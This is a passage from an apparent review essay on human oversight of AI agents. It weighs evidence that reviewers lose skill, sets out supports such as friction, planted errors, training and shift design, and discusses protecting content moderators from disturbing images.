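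The evidence about agents comes largely from personal accounts and from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which interviewed 17 experienced developers. Interviews can show that developers take shortcuts, but not whether their skills have declined. Researchers could test this directly by measuring how many faults people catch without AI help, having some of them oversee agents for several months, and then measuring everyone again.

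In a small study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to AI agents were no worse at fixing hidden faults than those who rarely did. This is slight evidence to the contrary, but the frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise. This is a good reason to expect that overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that overseeing them makes people less skilled.

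They propose six groups of supports:

- **Friction:** reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what would change their mind.
- **Fewer, better decisions:** software handles routine checks, and people review related actions together.
- **Monitoring of reviewers:** employers plant known errors, or look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.
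- **Training:** reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Scheduling:** reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Role design:** the reviewer knows the subject, doesn't benefit from approving the work and has no target for speed.

The evidence for breaks goes back the furthest, to Mackworth. Planted errors are the most useful for measurement, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who fear this may start looking for planted errors instead of real ones.

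Several of these supports are worth having even if the theory of skill loss is wrong. A reviewer with no speed target has less reason to rush, whether or not months of using AI have weakened their judgment. Regular practice without AI is harder to justify, because it takes paid time and its main purpose is to prevent a loss that nobody has yet measured in people who oversee agents.

### Protecting moderators from disturbing images

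Content moderators may spend long shifts looking at violent or sexual images, so their tools also have to limit the harm this does to them. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tried two simple measures with working reviewers and found that showing images in greyscale lessened the emotional impact, while fully blurring them made the job difficult. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) let crowdworkers uncover parts of a blurred image as needed, which reduced the emotional impact without making the workers slower or less accurate.

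Letting moderators control the blur seems the better design, since they can uncover a detail when the decision depends on it. Greyscale is easier to add, but it could hide a clue that depends on colour, such as the red of a bloodstain. Neither is easy to apply to a written transcript, because a reviewer usually has to read a disturbing passage to judge it.

Protecting moderators can also conflict with keeping them alert. Adding known violent images to a queue would show how many they catch, but would expose them to more violence. An employer could limit the exposure by testing with milder violations, though the results might not apply to the worst material.
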